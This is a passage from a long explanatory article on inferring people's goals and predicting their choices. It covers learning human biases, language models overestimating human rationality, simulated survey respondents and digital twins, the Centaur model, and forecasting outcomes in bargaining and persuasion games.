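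Confusing the reversed seller with the rational one causes no prediction errors, because both respond to a tax cut or a new buyer in exactly the same way. The same confusion would be disastrous for an assistant acting on the seller's behalf. A forecaster does need to distinguish the sellers in the first and last rows of the table. If they learn that no other buyer is coming, the one who was too optimistic will accept £85,000 and the other will still refuse.

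### What can fill the gap

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. One is that people are usually fairly competent at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed seller.

Economists rely on similar assumptions. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reanalyses a field experiment by Mas and Pallais in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard job and one with a different working arrangement. Some chose the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less. Mas and Pallais attributed these choices to inattention, and estimated that 25–30% of applicants were choosing at random. The choices alone don't rule out a strong dislike of flexibility.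 Assuming inattention is reasonable, but it changes the estimate of what the other applicants want.

Accounting for a specific bias can help a model infer more about what people want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time, while one that wrongly assumes impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Some errors reveal more than good decisions would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its move doesn't reveal which one is. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for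 the larger reward, which shows which one it is.

Asking people for their reasons provides evidence that their choices alone don't. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) reports that reasons taken from people's own explanations predicted their intention to buy a product better than reasons simulated by language models, which often made the forecasts worse. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect well enough, whereas a simulated customer might count the same ingredients in the product's favour. But these forecasts were of stated intentions, and people don't always do what they say they would. Negotiators also have cause to hide their reasons.

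Response times are harder to fake. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a slow choice may indicate a weak preference. But the link is imprecise, since response time in the matrix games was only weakly related to the game's complexity.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated 12 agents that moved around small grid worlds collecting rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half also chose with some randomness. The program assumed that an agent decides the same way in similar worlds. This assumption doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, that the agent wants the opposite of what it pursues and plans badly, so the program also needed either some worlds with known rewards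 or a starting assumption that the agent was close to optimal.

The researchers then planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans achieved. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's actions after the walls moved.

| Method | Reward obtained, average of 12 agents | Reward obtained, perfect agent | Actions predicted, perfect agent |
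|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Biases learned from worlds with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Biases learned, starting from near-optimal planning | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Biases learned with no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

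The method with no starting assumption predicted actions best but learned almost nothing about the rewards, a working example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. The exact formula learned the rewards well but predicted actions poorly, partly because several moves are often equally good and it can't predict which one the agent will pick. Accurate predictions of choices are therefore poor evidence that a model has found the goals behind them.

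Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning an agent's biases was small compared with the loss from planning with an approximate network. That holds for the perfect agent, where the exact formula obtained 98% of the reward. But when the same agent chose noisily, the formula obtained only 9%, while both learning methods stayed around 91%. All the agents were simulations with a few biases, so it would probably be harder to infer what real people want.

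### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human motives and errors, so they might supply the missing assumptions. In early tests, their predictions made people out to be too rational. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

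Liu and colleagues also used an experiment in which people ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, such as a sweet. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People, too, treat others as rational when they interpret their choices, so a language model's account of what someone wants can sound convincing to readers, who make the same mistake.

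Newer models have related problems, such as expecting people to reason further than they do. In the "beauty contest", players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If the others average 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who expects them to reason further and picks 10 will probably lose. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often lost this way by playing "too smart". The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

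More capable models may be worse at matching human judgements. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge how 121 new board games would turn out. GPT-5's judgements were closer to the game-theoretic solution than those of OpenAI's earlier model o3 (R² of 0.82, compared with 0.71), but further from those of human novices. It was also harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice.

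The evidence from 2026 is more mixed, and much of it concerns models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering follow the axioms of rational choice more closely than models that don't. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often rational answers to questions about beliefs. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction directly and found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people's responses vary. Overestimating people's rationality could cause this, but so could favouring the most common answer.

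### When a forecast needs the goals

If a situation has come up many times before, a forecaster can predict what people will choose without knowing their goals. Maia would predict chess moves equally well if its designers had no idea why people play. Goals become important when the incentives change. The two people who both chose the better option 73% of the time will respond differently if the other option becomes more attractive by 1 unit. The person with β = 2 will stay with the original choice only 27% of the time, and the person with β = 1 will do so 50% of the time. Although their past choices were identical, a forecaster now needs to know which of them is choosing, and can find out by observing how each responds to a change of known size.

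Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Rules fitted to past behaviour may fail under a new policy because people adapt to it. Laidlaw and Dragan note that models built around a reward tend to transfer to new settings more easily than imitation does. But they transfer only if a model using the inferred reward responds to the change as the person would.

A model can match people's choices without passing that test. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models choices between standard and premium products. Cues that presented the purchase as a treat made every model choose the premium product more often, as they do with people. The researchers were testing a theory that people do this because the cues make them care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where both changes could be measured, only 26% of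 model-cue combinations showed both. A model like this could match today's sales and still be wrong about the effect of a price rise.

The call-centre experiment is a direct test because the wage gap between the two jobs varied. As the gap changed, applicants shifted gradually from one job to the other. Saxena and colleagues found that language models switched abruptly, as if β were very high. The best model of a newer type, which gives a probability for each option on a list, reproduced the gradual shift. Someone who used the language models to plan a pay offer would expect a small raise to attract either almost nobody or almost everybody.

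## Can language models stand in for people?

Language models can often predict which way an average will move in an experiment, for instance which of several messages will most raise support for a policy. They are less reliable on the size of the effect and poor at predicting what a particular person will answer. The people they simulate also vary less than real people do. Training on records of human choices restores much of that variation but has improved forecasts for individuals far less.

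Most models of human decisions need their input in a fixed format, such as a payoff table or a board position. A language model predicts how a text will continue, so researchers can apply it to any decision they can describe in words, including decisions nobody has collected data on.

### Three ways to simulate a person

The simplest way to simulate people's responses is to ask a general-purpose language model to answer as a person would. The prompt describes the situation and often adds a profile, such as a married 45-year-old nurse in Ohio. Repeating this with many profiles to produce a simulated sample is called silicon sampling. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes from earlier tests that silicon sampling sometimes approximates human behaviour but is unreliable.

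Researchers can also create a digital twin of a real person by giving the model a record of that person, such as an interview transcript or answers to hundreds of survey questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that twins could be used outside research, for example to negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf.

Both of these methods change only the prompt, while fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on records of what people chose. This is behavioural cloning with the situation described in words.

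### Forecasting the results of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask everyone the same question. The effect of a text is the difference it makes to the average answer. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the participants and compared the groups' average simulated answers. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, each simulated participant had a profile that included age, education, ethnicity, gender and party.

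GPT-4's predictions of effects in social science experiments correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects about twofold, as taz reports, and human forecasters made the same mistake.

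A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with human results even when they overestimate every effect. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. A campaign could use these predictions to choose the strongest message, but it would expect twice the actual benefit when deciding whether the message was worth its cost. Halving every forecast would solve the problem if the model always overestimated by the same factor, but checking that requires human data from similar experiments.

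Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, large studies that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in total. Some included field experiments, which take place in everyday settings. The correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) found that their system predicted 71% of the conclusions from field experiments with nearly 100% accuracy and 18% with nearly 0% accuracy. Its average accuracy doesn't show how uneven these results were.

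A language model may also have read about an experiment during training, so it could be recalling the result. The usual check is to test it on studies published after its training data ends. Ashokkumar and colleagues did this, and the correlations remained high. Chen and colleagues used experiments from 2024 for the same purpose. This check rules out simple recall of a result, but a new study can still closely resemble an old one.

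### Digital twins and their baselines

Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. *AI-generated survey data*, a review of such studies, lists a normalised accuracy of 0.85 for the model's predictions of participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and divided the model's accuracy for each person by that person's consistency. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions both times and the model matches their original answer on 68%, the normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

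Dividing by a person's consistency is a sensible way to allow for noise, but a high score doesn't show that the model's predictions are specific to the individual. If 68% of people give the most popular answer to each question, always predicting that answer would also score 0.85 in this example. Comparing interview-based simulations with those built from other information is therefore more informative. The Decoder reports that the interview-based versions predicted better, except in economic games, where the interviews gave no advantage.

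Park and colleagues ran five social science experiments on both the people and the interview-based models, and the group results matched in four of them. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.98.

A test by researchers at Columbia University was less encouraging about individuals. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including personality tests, cognitive tests and financial decisions. They then compared the resulting "digital twins" with the real people on 164 new questions and tasks (InternetUA, *Цифрові двійники ШІ*, 2026). Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that the twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

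| Information about each person | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 |
| None | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Full record | 0.748 |

With the full record, accuracy was 0.119 higher than with random answers. A model given no information about the person achieved a gain of 0.105, or 88% of that, so most of the apparent success came from predicting how people in general answer.

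The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.197 with the full record and 0.145 with demographic facts alone. It measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins who do too. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The full record added some information about individuals, but very little.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. They also tended to be more rational than the people they represented, and reproduced irrational behaviour only when they cited classic studies from their training data. A psychologist who tested a twin on a famous bias could therefore mistake recall of published studies for a simulation of the person.

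### Why simulated people are too alike

The digital twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 measures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاول صنع «نسخة رقمية» من الإنسان... فماذا حدث؟*. Too little variation is the most consistent fault reported in this research, and it has a simple statistical cause.

In the two-room game, 70 of the 100 players take the 4 points and 30 walk on. A model that always predicts taking the points is right for 70% of them. A model that predicts taking the points 70% of the time and walking on 30% of the time matches the group's split exactly, but it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Selecting models for their accuracy on individuals therefore favours one that leaves out the variation between players.

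Giving a language model people's profiles doesn't necessarily help it predict their answers. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people support a policy. A model that gives everyone their group's most common answer will show 100% support among older people and none among younger people. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure will still be correct at 50%, even though both group figures are wrong.

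Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. Their companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), concluded that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

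The same mechanism could make experimental effects look too large. If a message raises support in a group from 45% to 55%, a model that gives everyone the most common answer will show a jump from 0% to 100%. A milder version of this may be one reason GPT-4 overestimated effects.

### Typical answers or the right spread

Saxena and colleagues compared eight language models with ten decision models, measuring typical answers and variation separately. Decision models, which became popular in 2026, read a situation, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text.

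Their first measure is the chance that a randomly drawn model answer is more common among people than a randomly drawn human answer. The second is the distance between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. For the 100 players, the scores would be:

| Simulated answers | Chance of a more typical answer | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 30% | 0.30 |
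| A 70% of the time | 21% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 15% | 0.20 |

A model that always answers A scores higher for typicality than people, who score only 21%. But its answers are further from the human distribution than a coin flip's.

In one test, language models and decision models used the profiles of 1,000 real US households to answer survey questions about how the households would change their spending and saving if their future earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. Each question had seven possible answers. The four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers better than every language model did. Most of the language models matched it less closely than picking each of the seven answers equally often would have. Neither type of model was consistently better at giving typical answers.

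In a set of economic games, the leading decision models came closer than language models to the distribution of human responses in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the remaining comparison showed no significant difference. But every language model gave more typical answers than the decision models did, and several gave more typical answers than people did. So which type of model is better depends on whether a forecaster wants the most likely response or the range of responses.

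A good score for spread can also be misleading, because human choices in some of these games are spread almost evenly, so a model can get close by spreading its guesses evenly. The leading decision models did beat an even spread on both measures. Nearly all the models also failed to reproduce the careless answers in the call-centre experiment. The developers trained all of them after the human data or experiments had appeared, so memorisation may have contributed to the results.

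*BehaviorBench*, a set of tests by Huang and colleagues, shows that newer models still have difficulty predicting individuals. One part uses a personality questionnaire with five possible answers per question, so random guessing would be 20% accurate. The best accuracy among 20 models was 32.4% when they had only a person's demographics, 43.1% when they also had the person's earlier answers, and 49.0% when they had all the person's other answers. In economic games with choices from 0 to 100, the lowest average error was 17.7 points when models had the person's previous rounds, and 24.8 when they had only the person's choices in other games.

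The standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' answers was 53% to 70% as large as that of people's answers. Learning how a population's answers are distributed is easier than learning which person will give which answer. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 649,394 records of human behaviour and other behavioural science material, the models' scores for matching group distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while their scores on individuals improved by only 4% to 12%.

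### Centaur: a language model trained on psychology experiments

The best-known attempt to model people by fine-tuning is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The experiments include the two-step task, choices between gambles and tests of memory.

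Psych-101 records each participant's session as text: the instructions, then what the person saw, chose and earned on every trial. The researchers trained the model to predict only the person's choices. They left the original network unchanged and trained small added components totaling 0.15% of its size.

Researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the others, as well as on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table converts the average log losses in the 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, into the probability that each model typically gave to the person's actual response. The cognitive models are specialised ones from the psychological literature.

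| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Beating such models is easier than it may seem, since recurrent networks with only a few units also beat established models of learning. But those small networks can't carry over to a task with a new cover story or to a new kind of problem. In the three-option task, the cognitive model did little better than the 33% expected from random guessing, while Centaur predicted choices about as well as it did in familiar experiments.

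For these forecasts, Centaur had access to everything the person had already done in the session. Feeding the model its own earlier choices instead is a harder test, because small errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the two-step task, the simulated participants ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as the real ones did.

Centaur's results were mixed on *BehaviorBench*, another test outside its training data. It reproduced 93% of the standard deviation of human answers and ranked second of 20 models for matching distributions, but it ranked 18th for predicting individuals. Given all of a person's other answers to the personality questionnaire, it predicted the missing one 36.1% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the best model. Some of this gap may arise because Centaur varies its answers, as in the example of the 100 players. Centaur also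 started from a much older language model than the top-ranked models did.

### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text that Centaur received in the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, and in a third they kept only the sequence of choices.

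A model that followed the false instruction would have predicted J on every trial and scored badly. Centaur instead predicted the recorded choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, both with the false instruction and with no instructions. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two tasks. Its predictions were significantly better with the original text, so it did use some of the information there. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices, and doesn't truly understand the task.

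This result gives little reason to doubt Centaur's forecasts in familiar experiments. The people in the data had received the original instructions, so Centaur could predict them well by ignoring a false one and continuing the pattern of their earlier choices. People also tend to repeat their choices. But the result undermines the broader claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment described in words, because real people told to press J every time would mostly do it. Even subtler changes to instructions can affect behaviour. In the two-step task, more detailed instructions made people's choices mainly model-based.

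Bowers and colleagues raise three objections to Centaur in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. First, they argue that it has not faced severe tests, so nobody knows whether it reproduces many of the effects that psychologists use to decide between theories. This objection applies to both prediction and explanation. Second, they argue that it lacks basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. This is mainly an objection to its predictions outside the conditions it learned from. Third, they argue that successful prediction isn't successful explanation, which would hold even if every forecast were right.

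Another critique mostly concerns explanation. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it. These models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If different systems can fit the data equally well, a good fit doesn't show that any of them works like a human mind.

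Evidence from inside language models supports this. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compared two versions of the model Qwen2.5, only one of which had additional training to follow instructions. The two versions made almost identical choices in simple games, and both had a detectable internal signal for how strongly the payoffs favoured one option. But after accounting for the payoffs themselves, the signal helped to predict the choice only in the version trained to follow instructions.

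### Games that nobody had played before

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried to build simulated people that would carry over to new situations, using prompts based on theories of behaviour instead of fine-tuning. A prompt to offer between $6 and $9 might match how people divide $20, but it makes no sense when they have only $5. A prompt that describes someone as self-interested but fair can apply to both amounts.

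Manning and Horton started with a game in which each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, and each lower request suggests another step of level-k reasoning. They wrote prompts for players who reason to different depths, and chose the mixture of prompts that made GPT-4o's answers best match a set of fewer than 200 human choices.

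They then tested the mixture on variants of the game. For comparison, they built other simulated players based on historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types or instructions to pick particular numbers. These players sometimes matched people in one variant but failed in others. In four new games, the mixture based on levels of reasoning had 53% to 73% less prediction error than plain GPT-4o.

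For a larger test, they generated 883,320 games by combining different ranges of choices, bonuses and ways of dividing the money. Some games rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did, 1.48 times that of a cognitive hierarchy model (a relative of level-k), and 1.38 times that of a Nash equilibrium.

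By these figures, plain GPT-4o was the worst of the four forecasters, so what it had learned about people in general was not enough by itself. The cognitive hierarchy model is a fairly weak benchmark, since noisy versions of level-k did much better than older theories in the matrix games, so the advantage over the best behavioural theory could be smaller.

This design guards against memorised experiments better than a training cut-off date does. Manning and Horton had built the simulated players months before they created the games, and the vast majority of the games can't have been in GPT-4o's training data. Because they drew the games at random from a set of 883,320, their estimates also apply to the rest of that set, but not to other games, let alone to decisions where people talk to each other first.

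A model that matches people's individual choices also won't necessarily give realistic results when two simulated people interact. Ferraz and colleagues tested four language models on all 144 basic types of game with two players and two options each. Three of the models had an estimated depth of reasoning close to people's, at about one step. But in the 18 games with two equilibria, where the players have to settle on the same one, pairs of these models succeeded only 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 47% to 53% for people. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, seemed to reason about two steps ahead, further than people typically do, yet it coordinated about as often as they did. A model chosen because its individual choices resemble people's could therefore fail to reach agreement far too often when it simulates both sides of a bargain.

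## How well can a negotiator's choices be predicted?

Models predict negotiators' choices better than simple rules do, but often only slightly. In one persuasion game, the best model predicted 76.9% of choices correctly, while always predicting acceptance would have been right 73.3% of the time. In laboratory bargaining, a model given only how two people changed their offers predicted breakdowns about as well as a model given the amount of money at stake, and neither was very accurate. Programs that negotiate with people often get good deals, but they can do so without predicting the other side's choices well.

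### What makes negotiation harder than a board game

Chess players see the same board and know that their opponent wants to win, but a negotiator usually doesn't know the other side's reservation value, the worst deal that side would accept. Asking is of limited use, because a buyer gains by claiming to have less money than they do. Negotiation also has no short list of legal moves. An offer can cover the price, the delivery date and the guarantee at once, and it can come with a threat, a promise or a question.

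People also turn down profitable deals that they consider unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing, so someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate with Humans?* (Lin and Kraus, 2010) cites an experiment in which people rejected unfair offers more often when they came from a person than from a computer.

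### Inferring a hidden limit

Suppose a seller thinks that a buyer's limit is equally likely to be 80 or 100. From earlier sales, the seller knows that buyers with a limit of 80 open with an offer of 70 in 60% of cases, and buyers with a limit of 100 do so in 30%. This buyer offers 70. To update the odds, the seller multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities:

1:1 × 0.6/0.3 = 2:1

The probability that the limit is 80 has risen from 50% to 67%.

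The seller now names a final price, which the buyer will accept if it is within the buyer's limit. If the goods cost the seller 50, asking 80 earns 30 for certain. Asking 100 earns 50, but only if the limit is 100, so it earns more on average only when the probability of that limit is above 60%. That probability is 33% after an opening offer of 70, so the seller should ask 80. After any other opening offer, the probability is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%, so the seller should ask 100.

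A buyer with a limit of 100 who expects this reasoning will offer 70, pay 80 and save 20. If all such buyers offer 70 as often as buyers with the lower limit, the ratio becomes 0.6/0.6 and the offer is no longer evidence of the buyer's limit. A seller who relies on the old records will still infer odds of two to one in favor of the lower limit. If buyers with a limit of 100 always offer 70, an offer of 70 implies a limit of 100 with probability 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, and a seller who has noticed the change will ask 100 again.

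Before the imitation starts, one negotiation in five fails. Half of all buyers have a limit of 80, and 40% of those buyers open with an offer other than 70. The seller then asks for more than their limit, and the negotiation fails even though both sides would have gained from a deal at 80.

### Breakdowns in the laboratory

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, studied failed negotiations with 110 people in California. In each of 120 rounds, two players had ten seconds to divide a sum of $1 to $6, which only one of them, the informed player, knew. They bargained by moving cursors along a scale and had a deal if the cursors stayed together for 1.5 seconds. Otherwise both got nothing.

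The informed player would like to pretend that the sum is small. Camerer and colleagues proved that in equilibrium, larger sums must lead to a deal at least as often as smaller ones, because otherwise the informed player would gain by pretending. Suppose the players split the money equally, always agree when there is $4, and agree 80% of the time when there is $3. An informed player who honestly reports $4 keeps $2. One who pretends that there is only $3 gives away $1.50 and keeps $2.50, but the 80% chance of a deal brings the average down to $2, so lying gains nothing.

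This reasoning allows several equilibria. The researchers worked out one that puts efficiency first, with as few breakdowns as possible, and one in which the players always split the money equally.

| Sum to divide | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals predicted, efficiency first | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deals predicted, always equal splits | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
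| Deals reached (line fitted to the data) | 37% | 47% | 56% | 66% | 72% | 79% |

Larger sums led to more deals, as the theory predicted, but the deal rate rose less steeply than in either version of the theory. Even with $6 to divide, nobody received anything in about a fifth of the games.

The players reached a deal in 3,819 of 6,432 games, so always predicting a deal would be right 59% of the time. Someone who knew the sum could predict a breakdown for $1 and $2 and a deal for the rest, and would be right about 65% of the time by the fitted rates. But outsiders rarely know the sum in real bargaining, so Camerer and colleagues tested whether a model could predict breakdowns from the cursors alone. They gave a LASSO regression 34 features of each game, such as the gap between the players' positions, the time since the last move and which player moved first. They trained it on seven of their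 eight sessions and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each session.

The measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen game that broke down as more likely to break down than a randomly chosen game that ended in a deal. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the start of a game, a model that uses only the sum has an AUC of about 0.67, as calculated from the fitted deal rates. After the first two seconds, the model that used only the cursors did about as well as one that used only the sum. A model that used both did better at every point in the game.

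The best predictors were the informed player's current offer and the gap between the two positions. The players' opening positions still helped prediction near the deadline, even after accounting for later cursor movements. A breakdown was also more likely when each player had settled on half of a different possible sum, for example one on $1 and the other on $2. Each may have been holding out for a different equal split.

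Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan and found much the same pattern. Deal rates were between 62% and 66%, including in a session with stakes five times as high. Cursor data again predicted breakdowns better than chance, and this time adding the sum as a predictor made no significant difference. The researchers describe the AUC values as modest, even with so much data from a highly controlled setting. They think recordings of what bargainers type and say are a promising addition. Real negotiations would provide such recordings, but both sides would also have hidden information.

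### Haggling on eBay

eBay lets sellers invite offers below the listed price. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 88 million listings, of which over 25 million led to bargaining. At the time of the study, each side could make up to three offers, and each offer expired after 48 hours.

If both sides knew each other's limits, standard theory would predict that they agree at once. The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, so a forecaster who always predicted it would be wrong two times out of three.

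A concern for fairness also affects which offers people accept. If a seller lists a camera at $100 and a buyer offers $60, the halfway point is $80. Backus and colleagues found that people often propose the halfway point, and that the other side is more likely to accept it than some offers that would give them more money. A model in which the chance of acceptance always rises with the money on offer cannot reproduce this pattern, no matter how much randomness it includes.

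For used goods, whether the two sides agreed, how many offers they made and the final price varied more with the buyer than with the seller or the item. A buyer's history should therefore be useful to a forecaster. Buyers with more bargaining experience got lower prices, as did patient buyers, whom Backus and colleagues identified by their choice of slower shipping. The researchers found these patterns in past exchanges and did not score forecasts of new ones, so the patterns suggest what a model should include but not how accurate it would be.

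### Programs that bargain with people

Lin and Kraus reviewed seven kinds of program that researchers had tested against people. One of them, QOAgent, makes the same kind of inference as the seller with the unknown buyer. It starts with a list of possible opponent types, each with different preferences, and updates their probabilities after every offer or reply. It reached more agreements than people did and got better deals for itself. Its main limitation is that it can't represent an opponent whose preferences match none of the types on its list.

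Other programs learn from records of human play. In the game Colored Trails, players trade the chips they need to cross a board of coloured squares. One program learned to predict whether a person would accept each possible trade, then used those predictions to propose the trade that was best for itself. It did better than human players and programs based on game-theoretic equilibrium.

None of the reviewed programs followed an equilibrium strategy. In an earlier experiment, a program that followed one kept repeating the same offer. The people negotiating with it became frustrated, and the talks often ended without a deal.

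These results measure how well the programs performed, which is a poor measure of how well they predicted people. In the unknown-buyer example, a seller who makes the best use of the opening offer earns 31 on average, while a seller who ignores it and always asks 80 earns 30. The forecast therefore adds only 1 to what the seller would earn from a sensible fixed price.

A program can also model the other side and still bargain less well than people do. The Guessing Heuristic agent infers from a person's offers which issues matter most to them, as someone might conclude that an employer who offers extra holiday but never extra pay cares more about pay. When people bargained as buyers against this program, they did somewhat better than the program did in the buyer's role. Its designers think this was because people forced the program to concede more than they did.

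### Persuasion with hotel reviews

In a persuasion game, one player knows something the other doesn't and benefits if the other makes a particular choice. In *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020) had pairs of people play ten rounds of such a game. In each round, an expert saw seven scored reviews of a hotel and sent one, without its score, to a decision-maker, who then chose to take the hotel or stay at home. The more often the decision-maker took the hotel, the more the expert earned. The decision-maker's payoff from a hotel was drawn at random from its seven scores, so an expert who always sent the most flattering review risked losing the decision-maker's trust.

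The researchers trained models on 408 games and tested them on 101 others with different hotels. Given the first few rounds of a game and the reviews from the remaining rounds, a model predicted every remaining choice.

| Forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guesses that match how often people took the hotel | 59.8% |
| Always "takes the hotel" | 73.3% |
| Best model using text features from the language model BERT | 73.3% |
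| Best model using hand-made text features | 76.9% |

The gain of 3.6 percentage points understates the model's value for predicting when persuasion will fail, because always predicting acceptance misses every refusal. The best model found about 57% of the refusals, and about 57% of the refusals it predicted were correct, as calculated from the scores that Apel and colleagues report. But no model had a smaller typical error than predicting the average when the task was to predict the share of hotels a player would take in the remaining rounds.

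The hand-made features recorded, for example, whether a review mentioned the staff and whether its negative part was longer than its positive part. They probably worked better than BERT's features because a network can't learn which aspects of a text matter from only a few hundred games.

### Facing an unfamiliar opponent

A negotiator often needs to predict how someone will respond to a strategy they haven't met before. To test such predictions, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, turned the hotel game into a phone app in which people faced six computer experts in turn. One expert always sent the best review. An honest one sent the best review if the hotel was good and the worst if it was bad. Players scored a point for taking a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, and had to reach a target score against each expert before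 meeting the next.

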